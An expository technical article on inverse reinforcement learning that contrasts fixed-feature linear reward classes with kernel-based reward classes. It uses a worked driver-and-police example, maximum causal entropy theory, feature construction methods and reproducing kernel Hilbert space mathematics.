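# Kernel rewards and fixed-feature rewards in inverse reinforcement learning

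## Inferring a reward from observed behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with the behaviour of an expert, usually a person, and searches for a reward function that explains it. Researchers have applied IRL to many problems, including taxi drivers' routes and the control of simulated helicopters.

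Every IRL method searches a set of reward functions, called its reward class, and the reward it infers depends on that class. One common class contains weighted sums of features that the designer chose before learning began. These are called fixed-feature, or linear, rewards. A much larger class contains functions built from a kernel, which is a numerical measure of how similar two situations are.

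### A driver and a police car

In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun tested their method on a simulated three-lane highway. The driver they wanted to imitate goes as fast as possible, but at most twice the speed of the surrounding traffic when within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. A simplified version of this driver is enough to define everything needed here.

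The two states are a clear road and a nearby police car, and the two actions are driving fast and driving slowly. The drive starts on a clear road, and at every later step a police car is near with probability 0.2, whatever the driver did before. Driving fast earns a reward of 1 on a clear road and −2 near a police car, while driving slowly earns 0.

This is a small Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ, which gives a reward t steps ahead the weight γᵗ. In the driver example, γ = 0.9. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the expected discounted sum of rewards from following it.

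The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted expected number of times it visits each state-action pair:

ρ(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a} ]

With γ = 0.9, the discounted weights of all the steps add up to 10. The first step is on clear road and has weight 1, and the later steps have a total weight of 9. A fifth of that 9, or 1.8, falls near a police car, which leaves 8.2 of the total on clear road. The table compares a cautious driver, who slows down only near the police, with one who always drives fast.

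| State and action | Reward | Occupancy, cautious driver | Occupancy, always fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear, fast | 1 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Clear, slow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Police near, fast | −2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Police near, slow | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Value of the policy | | 8.2 | 4.6 |

Each value in the bottom row is the sum of occupancy times reward over the rows above. So a policy's value depends on the policy only through its occupancy measure.

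A feature is a number computed from a state and an action, and a policy's feature expectation is the expected discounted sum of the features. In the driving example, the first feature equals 1 when the car is fast, and the second equals 1 when it is fast near a police car. The cautious driver's feature expectation is (8.2, 0) and the reckless driver's is (10, 1.8). The reward in the table is a weighted sum of these features with weights 1 and −3. Applying the same weights to the feature expectations gives each policy's value, which is 8.2 − 0 = 8.2 for the cautious driver and 10 − 5.4 = 4.6 for the reckless driver.

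Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered tasks like driving, where it is hard to specify how a driver's goals trade off against one another. They assumed that the expert's reward was linear in known features. Under that assumption, a policy with the same feature expectations as the expert achieves the same expected reward, even if the weights are unknown, and their method relies on this result. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the one-line derivation, which moves the weights outside the expectation. The derivation fails when the true reward lies outside the span of the features.

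### Too many rewards fit

In the inverse problem, the learner is given the MDP without its reward r, along with demonstrations, which are sequences of states and actions. It must find a reward that explains the demonstrations. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised every reward function for which a given policy is optimal, and found too many for the policy alone to determine the reward.

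Their condition, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* reproduces, covers rewards that depend on the state alone. List those rewards in a vector R, write P₁ for the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's actions, and P_a for the matrix under some alternative action a. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative,

(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

The factor (I − γP₁)⁻¹R lists the expected discounted reward from each state when following the expert's policy, so the inequality means that no alternative action leads, on average, to states with higher value. If every entry of R is the same constant c, every state has the value c/(1 − γ). The average value over next states is then the same for every action, so the left-hand side is zero and the condition holds for any policy. A constant reward is therefore always a consistent explanation of a driver's behaviour,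 even though it gives the driver no reason to prefer slowing down near the police over maintaining speed.

Ng and Russell called this degeneracy. They used a heuristic to choose among the rewards that pass the test, preferring rewards that make the expert's action beat the next-best action by a wide margin, and small rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. These preferences are sensible, but they come from the designer and nothing in the demonstrations supports them.

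Ng and Russell argued for inferring the reward rather than just copying the policy because the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A reward can be used to plan on a new road with different traffic, while a copied policy covers only the states somebody demonstrated. Planning also makes errors in the reward more harmful, because a planner searches for the highest-scoring behaviour and so will find the places where the reward is too high. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) gives this problem as a motive for IRL, since people find it very hard to write rewards that never encourage bad behaviour. Inferred rewards can still lead to harmful side effects and to reward hacking, in which the agent collects reward in ways its designer did not intend, the same failures that Hadfield-Menell, Milli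 and colleagues addressed for hand-written rewards in *Inverse Reward Design*.

### An expert who sometimes slips

Strict optimality is also a bad description of people, and assuming it makes the degeneracy worse. Suppose the driver slows down near police cars nine times out of ten and speeds past once. An optimal agent takes two different actions in the same state only if both are equally good. The one lapse therefore rules out every reward that makes slowing down the better choice, and leaves the rewards that make the driver indifferent.

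Most current methods therefore assume a noisy expert, who usually takes the better action and takes a worse one with a probability that falls as the cost of the mistake rises. Three equations, the soft Bellman equations, define this agent:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over next states s′

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summing over actions a

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

Q is the value of an action, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. V is the value of a state. It is a "soft" maximum of the Q values, the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, whereas the ordinary Bellman equations use the largest Q value. The third equation makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q), and subtracting V from Q in the exponent makes the probabilities add up to one.

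When a police car is near, solving the equations for the example gives a discounted future worth 9.68 at either speed, because speed does not affect where the next police car appears. So Q is 9.68 for slow and 9.68 − 2 = 7.68 for fast, and V is log(exp 9.68 + exp 7.68) = 9.81. The probability of speeding is exp(7.68 − 9.81), about 0.12. On a clear road, where speeding gains 1, the same calculation gives 0.73. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would make the driver choose the higher-value speed almost every time, because choices in this model become less random as the differences in reward grow.

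Future value cancelled in that example only because of how the example is built. If speeding near a police car also led to a position worth 1 more from the next step on, the gap between the two Q values would shrink from 2 to 1 and the driver would speed 27 per cent of the time. Choices reveal differences in Q, and the learner has to work out how much of each difference comes from immediate reward and how much from future reward. This is not always possible, because potential shaping, a family of changes to the reward that shift value between present and future, leaves every choice unchanged.

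Besides being mathematically convenient, the soft maximum makes routes of equal reward equally likely, which *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) illustrates with a road map. Three routes of equal reward lead from A to B; one separates from the others at the start, and the other two share their first stretch. An agent that judges each first turn by the best route beyond it sees a tie, so it takes the lone route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. With the soft maximum, the value of the shared stretch is higher by log 2 because two good routes lie beyond it, and the agent takes each route a third of the time. On GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, the routes predicted by the soft-maximum model overlapped the real ones for 78.8 per cent of the distance, compared with 77.7 per cent at best for the version with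 the ordinary maximum and 72.4 per cent for predicting the fastest route. The improvement over the fastest route is worthwhile, but the soft maximum itself adds little on this measure.

Because the model assigns a probability to every action, it can score a candidate reward. The log-likelihood of the demonstrations is the sum, over every recorded decision, of the log-probability of the action taken:

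log P(D | r) = Σ ( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

For the driver who slowed nine times in ten near the police, the true reward scores 9 × (−0.13) + (−2.13) = −3.27. A constant reward makes slowing and speeding equally likely and scores 10 × log ½ = −6.93. A reward that penalises speeding by log 9, about 2.2, gets the best possible score, −3.25. Because the driver's choices are noisy, the constant reward no longer fits as well as any other. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the constant-reward example has wrongly suggested that rewards can never be recovered, when it applies to perfectly optimal experts and not to noisy ones like this driver. Ten decisions still narrow down the reward very little, because penalties of 2 and 2.2 fit them almost equally well.

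### Maximum causal entropy

The noisy-expert model, which looks like an assumption about psychology, can also be derived from a principle for choosing among policies. Matching feature expectations does not determine a single policy, since many policies usually produce the same ones. In 2008, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues proposed choosing the most random of these policies, arguing that any other choice builds in preferences the data do not support. Entropy measures this randomness. For a choice between two actions, it is zero when the choice is certain and log 2 when both actions are equally likely.

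Their first version fitted a distribution over whole paths, which works well when actions have predictable results. When chance plays a part, randomness in the path mixes the driver's choices with the world's luck, and maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes merely because they are uncertain. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by counting only the randomness of each action given what the agent knows when it acts. The driver choosing a speed now does not know whether a police car will be near at the next step, so the model must not let that future fact inform the choice. In the discounted form that Gleave and Toyer use, the problem is:

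maximise over π:  E_π[ Σₜ −γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

subject to:  E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = the expert's feature expectation

with π(· | s) a probability distribution in every state. Here φ is the list of features. The solution is the noisy expert of the soft Bellman equations, with a reward equal to a weighted sum of the features in φ. The weights are whatever it takes to satisfy the constraint. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also proved a guarantee: among all predictors that know only the feature expectations and the dynamics, this policy has the smallest worst-case log-loss, a standard penalty for assigning low probability to what then happens. For linear rewards the procedure amounts to maximising the log-likelihood, with one wrinkle that Gleave and Toyer point out: when γ is below 1, the matching likelihood is a discounted one, in which a decision at step t counts only γᵗ.

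The reward class affects the inferred reward through φ. In the example, the noisy driver speeds with probability 0.73 on a clear road and 0.12 near the police. With unlimited demonstrations, the feature expectation is 6.21 for driving fast and 0.21 for driving fast near a police car. When both features are available, the maximum causal entropy policy reproduces the driver's behaviour exactly, with weights of 1 and −3. Without the second feature, the only constraint is a total of 6.21 for driving fast, and the most random policy that meets it speeds with probability 0.62 whether or not police are near. The corresponding reward is about 0.5 for each step of driving fast. A machine that later maximises this reward will always drive fast. It earns 4.6 under the true reward, less than the roughly 5.6 that the driver collected despite making mistakes.

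More data would not have helped, because no reward in the smaller class can represent the reason for slowing down. Allowing every possible reward function does not solve the problem either. Levine and colleagues note that maximising the log-likelihood without relating the rewards in different states to one another is unlikely to produce a reward that has meaningful structure or carries over to new states.

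Fixed-feature rewards and kernel rewards are two classes between these extremes, and both can be used in the same inference problem. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) study very large populations of interacting agents. They state a single maximum causal entropy problem and solve it twice, once with φ as a finite list of features and once with φ taking values in a kernel's function space. The choice of class determines which rewards are available to explain the demonstrated behaviour. The remaining questions are what the larger class can explain that the smaller one cannot, and how much of the added freedom the demonstrations can determine.

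## Rewards built from fixed features, and what they cannot express

A fixed-feature reward with k features has the form:

r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θₖφₖ(s, a)

The learner has to find the k weights in θ. Choi and Kim observed in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most IRL algorithms assume a reward of this form, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still introduces IRL with it. The form became standard because it lets the learner do as well as the expert by matching k numbers.

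### Matching the features is enough

Write μ(π) for the feature expectation of a policy π, and μ_E for the expert's. Suppose the true reward is θ · φ for some unknown θ of length at most 1, and the learner has found a policy π whose feature expectation lies within a distance ε of the expert's. Then:

value of π = E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ θ · φ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = θ · μ(π), and in the same way the expert's value is θ · μ_E

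| θ · μ(π) − θ · μ_E | ≤ ‖θ‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The first line is the earlier result for an exact match. The second extends it to a near match using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds an inner product by the product of the two vectors' lengths. Together they give Abbeel and Ng's guarantee. The argument works for every θ of length at most 1, so the same policy comes within ε of the expert under all of those rewards.

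Their algorithm finds such a policy by keeping a list. At each round it looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, then plans the best policy for those weights and adds it. Once the margin falls to ε, some random mixture of the listed policies has a feature expectation within ε of the expert's. The number of demonstrations it needs depends on the number of features and not on the number of states. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

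m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

trajectories. In practice far fewer can do. On a grid of 16,384 squares with 64 features, a few trajectories brought the algorithm close to the expert's performance, while methods that copied the expert's actions needed many more. In a driving simulator, two minutes of demonstration were enough to imitate each of five styles. One of these was "nasty" driving, which meant hitting as many cars as possible, and the weight on collisions duly came out positive.

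Abbeel and Ng point out that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights. Its bound compares two policies in one environment, so it does not cover using θ to plan on a different road, even if the features are right.

### A convex search for the weights

When maximum causal entropy is applied to a fixed-feature reward, the search for the weights is convex, so it has no local minima in which to get stuck. To see why, take any θ and define

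D(θ) = max over π of { H(π) + θ · (μ(π) − μ_E) }

where H(π) is the causal entropy of the policy. For one fixed policy, the expression in braces is a straight-line function of θ, and the maximum of any collection of straight-line functions is convex. D is the dual of the maximum causal entropy problem, and the weights are its Lagrange multipliers, one for each feature that has to match. The gradient of D is μ(π_θ) − μ_E, where π_θ is the policy that attains the maximum. A step downhill therefore raises the weight of any feature that the expert accumulates more of than the model does, and the steps stop when the two agree.

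Alkır and colleagues obtain an explicit formula for the dual in their population games. Each agent in such a game responds to how the whole population is spread over the states, and the demonstrations come from an equilibrium in which that spread stays constant. Values and feature expectations are long-run averages per step here, in place of discounted sums. Write d_E(s) for the share of the population in state s. The dual is then to minimise, over θ and two further sets of multipliers λ and β,

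log Σ exp ℓ(s, a) − θ · μ_E − Σ λ(s) d_E(s)

where ℓ(s, a) = log d_E(s) + θ · φ(s, a) + λ(s) + Σ β(s′) ( P(s′ | s, a) − d_E(s′) )

The fitted model visits each state-action pair with a frequency proportional to exp ℓ(s, a). The multipliers λ and β hold the population at its observed distribution and keep the visits consistent with the transition probabilities. Fitting the model does not require solving a planning problem at each step, because the gradient is a sum over state-action pairs.

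Alkır and colleagues prove that gradient descent is safe with a constant step size of up to 1/L, where L = 6M²√(|S||A|) and M bounds the size of the features and the other vectors in ℓ. They also prove that the squared distance to the solution shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step if the features, transition probabilities and state indicators are not redundant.

Their test case is a model of spreading malware. An agent's infection has one of ten severities x, from 0 to 0.9. Repairing resets it to 0, while doing nothing moves it at random to the same severity or a worse one. The reward is

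r = −0.1 x − 1 · x · x̄ − 0.4 · (1 if the agent repairs)

where x̄ is the average severity in the population. The three features are x, x · x̄ and the repair indicator, so the reward class contains the true reward by construction. In equilibrium the expert repairs at severity 0.5 and above and never below. After 80,000 steps of gradient descent, the recovered policy repairs with probability 0.11 at severity 0.4, 0.86 at 0.5 and 0.98 at 0.6. Its largest error, 0.136, is at the boundary state 0.5.

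Three features suffice in this game, but the experiment does not really test them, because the population's distribution already determines the policy. An agent that starts at 0.4 or lower and does nothing is as likely to land on 0.5 as on 0.4. The only other way to be at 0.5 is to have been there already and done nothing. The population shares at 0.4 and 0.5 are equal, at 7.3 per cent each, so no agent at 0.5 can be doing nothing. The same reasoning fixes the policy in every other state, and the method would have found the same answer with no reward features. The error of 0.136 comes from stopping early, because the expert repairs with certainty and a model built from exponentials reaches certainty only as its parameters grow without limit. The constant-factor guarantee does not cover this case, since it would need 19 vectors to span 21 dimensions, which is impossible.

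The data also contain only two distinct reward features, because the average severity x̄ in the demonstrated population is always 0.317, so x · x̄ equals 0.317 times x. At best, the total penalty on severity, 0.1 + 0.317 = 0.417, can be recovered from the demonstrations, but not how it divides between an agent's own infection and its interaction with everybody else's. In a population with an average severity of 0.6, the true penalty would be 0.7, but a fit that put the whole 0.417 on the agent's own infection would still give 0.417.

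### Two attributes that interact

A fixed-feature reward is linear in its weights, but the features themselves can be any functions of the state and action, such as the square of a speed or an indicator for one stretch of road. Abbeel and Ng note that every reward function is linear if each state-action pair has its own feature. The rewards that a fixed-feature model cannot express therefore depend on which features the designer chose.

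A small change to the driver example shows how a sensible list of features can fail. Suppose driving fast earns 1 away from the police and −1 near them, driving slowly earns 0, and a police car is near half the time whatever the driver does. The designer supplies a constant and two features, one that equals 1 when the car is fast and one that equals 1 when police are near. The list includes both facts that matter to the driver. The least-squares fit to the true reward is as follows.

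| Situation | True reward | Additive fit | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear, fast | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clear, slow | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Police near, fast | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Police near, slow | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The fit has a constant of 0.5, a weight of −1 on being near the police and a weight of 0 on speed. The weight on speed is 0 because driving fast and driving slowly have the same average reward across the two conditions.

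No choice of weights in an additive reward can make the driver prefer speed on a clear road and caution near the police. In any reward of the form c + θ₁ · fast + θ₂ · near, the difference r(fast) − r(slow) is θ₁ in both conditions, but the true difference is 1 on a clear road and −1 near the police. Since speed does not affect what happens next in this example, this difference alone determines which speed the driver prefers.

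Dynamics can hide the problem. On a road where slowing down keeps the car beside the police for longer, an additive reward could reproduce the slowing by rewarding the car for being near the police. A planner using that reward on another road would seek out police cars.

One more feature removes the difficulty completely. If the list includes the product fast × near, which equals 1 only when both attributes do, then

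r = fast − 2 · (fast × near)

is exactly the true reward, and it is still linear in the weights. The hard part is to know beforehand that this product belongs on the list. For a simulated highway with a similar driver, Choi and Kim used 31 yes-or-no attributes describing speed, lane and distance to other vehicles. There are 465 pairs among them. If a rule can require each attribute to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, there are 3³¹ rules, or about 600 trillion.

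### What a misspecified fit returns

A learner given the wrong list of features can converge with no sign that the list is wrong. The noisy version of this driver speeds 73 per cent of the time on a clear road and 27 per cent of the time near the police. With γ = 0.9 and each condition occupying half of the discounted total of 10, the expert's feature expectation is 5 for driving fast and 5 for being near the police. The maximum causal entropy policy for the additive features puts a weight of 0 on speed and drives fast half the time in both conditions. Its feature expectations are also 5 and 5, so the gradient is zero and the optimisation has converged. Yet the fitted driver ignores the police, as in the earlier example with a feature missing. Under the true reward, the expert's expected return is 2.3 and the fitted policy's is 0.

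Such a match is always available, because the expert's own policy satisfies the matching constraint for any list of features, however poor. A zero gradient shows that the optimiser has converged, but it doesn't show whether the class contains the true reward. Alkır and colleagues similarly note that when the true reward lies outside the class of kernel rewards, their algorithm still returns the reward that solves the matching problem within it. They leave the formal analysis of misspecified rewards to others.

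Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward equals θ · φ plus an error term, a policy that matches the expert's features does worse than the expert by at most a constant times the largest error. They call this graceful degradation, but the constant can be large. The error can lower the learner's reward and raise the expert's at every step, so the constant is 2/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ = 0.9. The additive fit to the driver's reward has a largest error of 0.5, so the bound allows a loss of 10.

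The loss can be that large. Suppose a cautious driver speeds only on clear road, while a perverse one speeds only near the police. Both drive fast half the time and are near the police half the time, so their feature expectations are identical. Yet the cautious driver earns 5 and the perverse driver earns −5, the best and worst values that any policy can achieve. A learner that matched the additive features perfectly could end up with either policy.

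Comparing the noisy expert and the fitted policy on a feature outside the list can expose the failure. The expectation for fast × near is 1.3 for the expert and 2.5 for the fitted policy. But anyone who thought to check that product would probably have already put it on the list.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning From Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, looked for signs of a missing feature without starting from a candidate. Their robot estimates how well the rewards it can represent explain a person's input, and it learns less from input that all of them explain badly. In the driver example, the best explanation using an additive reward is that the person picks a speed by tossing a coin, which is suspicious if the person is a competent driver. However, a careless driver who does choose at random would look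 the same. The designer can infer from low confidence that something may be missing, but can't identify it from that alone.

### Changing the features and keeping the weighted sum

Several methods build or choose the features from the demonstrations, so the designer does not have to guess them. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) presents one such algorithm, FIRL. The designer supplies a large collection of simple component features, and FIRL combines those relevant to the expert's behaviour into logical conjunctions, such as "fast and near police". It returns these constructed features along with the reward.

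On a simulated highway where the expert's average speed was 2.41, FIRL's policy averaged 2.31, while two linear methods without constructed features averaged about 1.06, barely above the minimum speed of 1. The gap in the share of mispredicted actions was much smaller, at 22.9 per cent for FIRL and 27.0 per cent for the better linear method. A competing method that also built new features matched the expert's average speed exactly when it started from a speed feature, but its policy sometimes sped in the right-hand lane, which the expert's did not.

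Choi and Kim also build conjunctions, but they infer the list of features. Their prior probability distribution favours short lists drawn from few attributes, and their algorithm samples lists and weights that explain the demonstrations well. They tested it on a grid of coloured objects, where the true reward depended on the distances to objects of two colours. The algorithm found four features, compared with 21 for FIRL, and its rewards led to better policies than FIRL's. Two of the four features involve a third colour that has no effect on the true reward, so even a short, readable list can include features that fit the data by chance.

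On 500 taxi trips in San Francisco, their method predicted 86.3 per cent of turns and 48.7 per cent of the route by distance. A Bayesian method that used the original attributes as features predicted 85.0 and 46.9 per cent. The constructed features were easy to interpret. One of them, for example, penalises most turns off a highway, except the soft right that leads to an exit. But on this task they added less than two percentage points on either measure.

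In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) work with continuous states. Their candidate features are the state variables and all their squares and pairwise products. Matching the expectations of these features means matching the mean and covariance of the states the expert visits. If the state included speed and distance to the police, the list would automatically include their product, but it would have no term for a rule with three conditions, such as one about speeding near police in the rain.

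To choose among candidate features, the method estimates the probability of each demonstrated trajectory and keeps the features whose totals along a trajectory best predict the logarithm of that probability. It does this because, in a maximum entropy model, a trajectory's log-probability is a weighted sum of those totals. The estimate is crude because it multiplies the probabilities of the states as if they were independent. Scoring features one at a time can also discard two that are useful only together.

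They compared the selected features with several alternatives on three standard control problems: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging a two-link arm above a line. The table gives the average true reward over ten test runs, where higher is better.

| Features | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State variables only | −467.8 | 8.4 | −500 |
| Picked by hand | −214.1 | 92.9 | −500 |
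| All candidates | −220.8 | 114.7 | −132.3 |
| Selected candidates | −216.8 | 454.9 | −134.6 |
| Policy trained on the true reward | −157.0 | 500 | −73.5 |

The hand-picked features failed on two problems out of three, even though the researchers chose them with knowledge of the tasks and refined them by trial and error. Using every candidate feature can also work badly. On CartPole, the full list scored about a quarter as much as the selected one. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest that noise and chance correlations in the extra features caused this. Ten runs per task is a small sample, but the differences on CartPole are very large.

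Language models can also suggest candidate features, since they encode some knowledge of what usually matters in driving or robotics. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model within an evolutionary search to write the entire reward as a program, rather than just features for a weighted sum, guided by the expert's trajectories. In tests on simulated robots, instruction-following in a grid world and tasks on an Android phone, the programs were accurate rewards and led to strong policies. A program can express the interaction between speed and police in a single "if" statement, and it is easier for a person to read than a neural network that learns its own features. However, the reward class becomes whatever programs the model is likely to write, which is difficult to describe and even harder to prove anything about.

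Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, need no candidates at all, because they derive the features from the expert's policy. They begin by fitting a policy with adjustable parameters to the demonstrations. If that policy is optimal, no small change to its parameters can increase the expected reward, so

Σ ρ(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) Q(s, a) = 0

where ρ is the occupancy measure and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The equation is linear in Q, so its solutions form a linear space, and any basis of that space is a set of features for Q. Subtracting each feature's average over the expert's actions in a state turns it into a feature for the reward. Among the weighted sums of these features, the method picks the one that most heavily penalises departures from the expert's policy.

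A designer still has to choose the form of the policy, with similar consequences. A policy model with a single probability of speeding would omit the police car's effect on speeding before any reward was calculated. A very flexible model imposes more constraints on the reward and can overfit the demonstrations. Even the most flexible model leaves the reward with at least one degree of freedom per state, because the action probabilities in each state must sum to one.

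Features derived in this way have values only at the state-action pairs the expert visited. In continuous environments, Metelli and colleagues estimate the values at other pairs by averaging those of the nearest visited pairs, weighting each by a Gaussian kernel, which decreases smoothly with distance.

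## How a kernel represents a reward function

Metelli and colleagues used a kernel only to extend a reward they had already found. A kernel can also define the reward class from the start. The designer then specifies how similar any two state-action pairs are, and this determines the features.

### From similarities to a space of functions

Write z for a state-action pair. A kernel is a symmetric function k(z, z′) that is positive semidefinite, which means that for any pairs z₁, …, zₙ and any numbers c₁, …, cₙ,

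Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ cⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ 0

The condition rules out similarities that contradict one another. Suppose A is completely similar to B, and B to C, but A has no similarity to C. With values of 1 for "completely similar" and 0 for "not at all", the numbers 1, −1 and 1 make the sum −1, so no kernel has these values. The most common kernel is the Gaussian, which applies when each pair has a description as a list of numbers:

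k(z, z′) = exp( −‖z − z′‖² / 2σ² )

The kernel equals 1 when two descriptions are the same and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by the width σ.

Holding one pair fixed and letting the other vary gives a function, k(·, z), which for the Gaussian is a bump centred on z. Weighted sums of such functions are the simplest kernel rewards:

r = Σᵢ αᵢ k(·, zᵢ)

The pairs zᵢ are the anchor points of the sum. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning*, define the inner product of r with a second such function g = Σⱼ βⱼ k(·, yⱼ) as

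⟨r, g⟩ = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ βⱼ k(zᵢ, yⱼ)

One function can have several expansions, so it is worth checking that the answer does not depend on which one we use. Summing over i first turns the right-hand side into Σⱼ βⱼ r(yⱼ), which involves only the values of r and not its coefficients. Summing over j first does the same for g. If g is a single kernel function k(·, z), the result is the reproducing property:

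r(z) = ⟨r, k(·, z)⟩

So evaluating a reward at a point is the same as taking an inner product. The inner product of r with itself is its squared norm:

‖r‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives |r(z)|² ≤ k(z, z) ‖r‖². For a Gaussian kernel, k(z, z) = 1, so the absolute value of the reward never exceeds the norm. The norm also limits how much the reward can differ between similar pairs.

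The last step is to add the limits of Cauchy sequences of these finite sums, meaning sequences in which the norm of the difference between two sums goes to zero as both move further along the sequence. The same inequality makes the sums' values converge at every z, so each limit is again a function. The completed space is called the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and every kernel has exactly one.

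### Still a weighted sum of features

The reproducing property has the same form as a fixed-feature reward θ · φ(z), with r in the place of the weights and k(·, z) in the place of the features. A kernel reward is therefore still linear, but its list of features can be infinite. For a single number x and a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1, the list is easy to write out:

k(x, x′) = e^(−x²/2) · e^(−x′²/2) · e^(x x′) = Σₙ φₙ(x) φₙ(x′), with φₙ(x) = e^(−x²/2) xⁿ / √(n!) for n = 0, 1, 2, …

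The kernel k has one feature for every power of x. A computer never has to evaluate these features, because k(x, x′) directly gives the inner product of the infinite feature lists for x and x′.

Fixed-feature rewards are a special case of kernel rewards. For any features φ₁, …, φₖ, we can define the kernel k(z, z′) = φ(z) · φ(z′). Its RKHS contains exactly the rewards θ · φ, and the norm of a reward is the length of the shortest weight vector that produces it. The matrix of kernel values between any number of pairs has rank no greater than the number of features, so the kernel has finite rank. The kernel (z · z′ + 1)² also has finite rank. Its features are a constant, the attributes, their squares and their pairwise products. Apart from the constant, these are the candidate features that Baimukashev and colleagues started from.

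Alkır and colleagues point out that, conversely, Σᵢ αᵢ k(z, zᵢ) is an ordinary fixed-feature reward once the anchor points are fixed, with the similarities to the anchors as its features. Any program that stores a finite number of anchors therefore fits a linear reward. This approach differs from the methods of the previous section in where the features come from and, if the fit penalises the norm, in which weights the fit favours.

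Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also holds when the list of features is infinite. The feature expectation of a policy becomes a function in the RKHS, μ(π) = E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ k(·, zₜ) ], and the value of the policy is ⟨r, μ(π)⟩. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2025) use this identity to prove the exact-match result in *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*. The bound for a near match has the same form as before, with ‖r‖ in place of ‖θ‖.

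However, Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of demonstrations grows with the number of features, k, so it is useless when k is infinite. Vakili and Olkhovskaya (2024), in *Kernel-Based Function Approximation for Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about guarantees for linear models in ordinary reinforcement learning, which also depend on the number of features. They use a measure of the kernel's complexity instead.

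The size of the kernel functions is enough to bound the error in estimating the expert's feature expectation. If k(z, z) = 1, each trajectory contributes a function of norm at most 1/(1 − γ), so the average over m independent trajectories has a root-mean-square error of at most 1/((1 − γ)√m). With γ = 0.9 and ten thousand trajectories, the bound is 0.1, regardless of the number of features.

### The price of a feature

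The features behind a kernel are not unique, but one choice of them makes the norm easy to read. Mercer's theorem, which holds for continuous kernels on closed and bounded sets, writes the kernel as

k(z, z′) = Σₘ λₘ ψₘ(z) ψₘ(z′)

with positive numbers λₘ. *On Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) obtains these from the operator that turns a function f into ∫ k(z, z′) f(z′) dz′. The ψₘ are its eigenfunctions, which the operator only rescales, and the λₘ are the eigenvalues by which it rescales them. On a finite set of pairs, the integral becomes a sum and the ψₘ are the eigenvectors of the matrix of kernel values.

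Vakili and Olkhovskaya write a function in the RKHS as Σₘ wₘ √λₘ ψₘ, with squared norm Σₘ wₘ². If cₘ = wₘ √λₘ is the amount of ψₘ in the reward, then

r = Σₘ cₘ ψₘ and ‖r‖² = Σₘ cₘ² / λₘ

Each eigenfunction is a feature, and including it with a coefficient of 1 adds 1/λₘ to the squared norm, where λₘ is its eigenvalue. Features with smaller eigenvalues therefore increase the norm more for the same coefficient.

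For a kernel that depends only on the difference z − z′, waves of different frequencies take the place of the eigenfunctions. Hofmann and colleagues show that the squared norm sums the function's squared amplitude at each frequency, divided by the kernel's Fourier transform at that frequency. With a one-dimensional Gaussian kernel of width 1, the contribution of a wave of fixed amplitude and angular frequency ω grows as exp(ω²/2). A wave with ω = 2 adds 7.4 times as much to the squared norm as a nearly flat wave of the same amplitude, and a wave with ω = 4 adds about 3,000 times as much.

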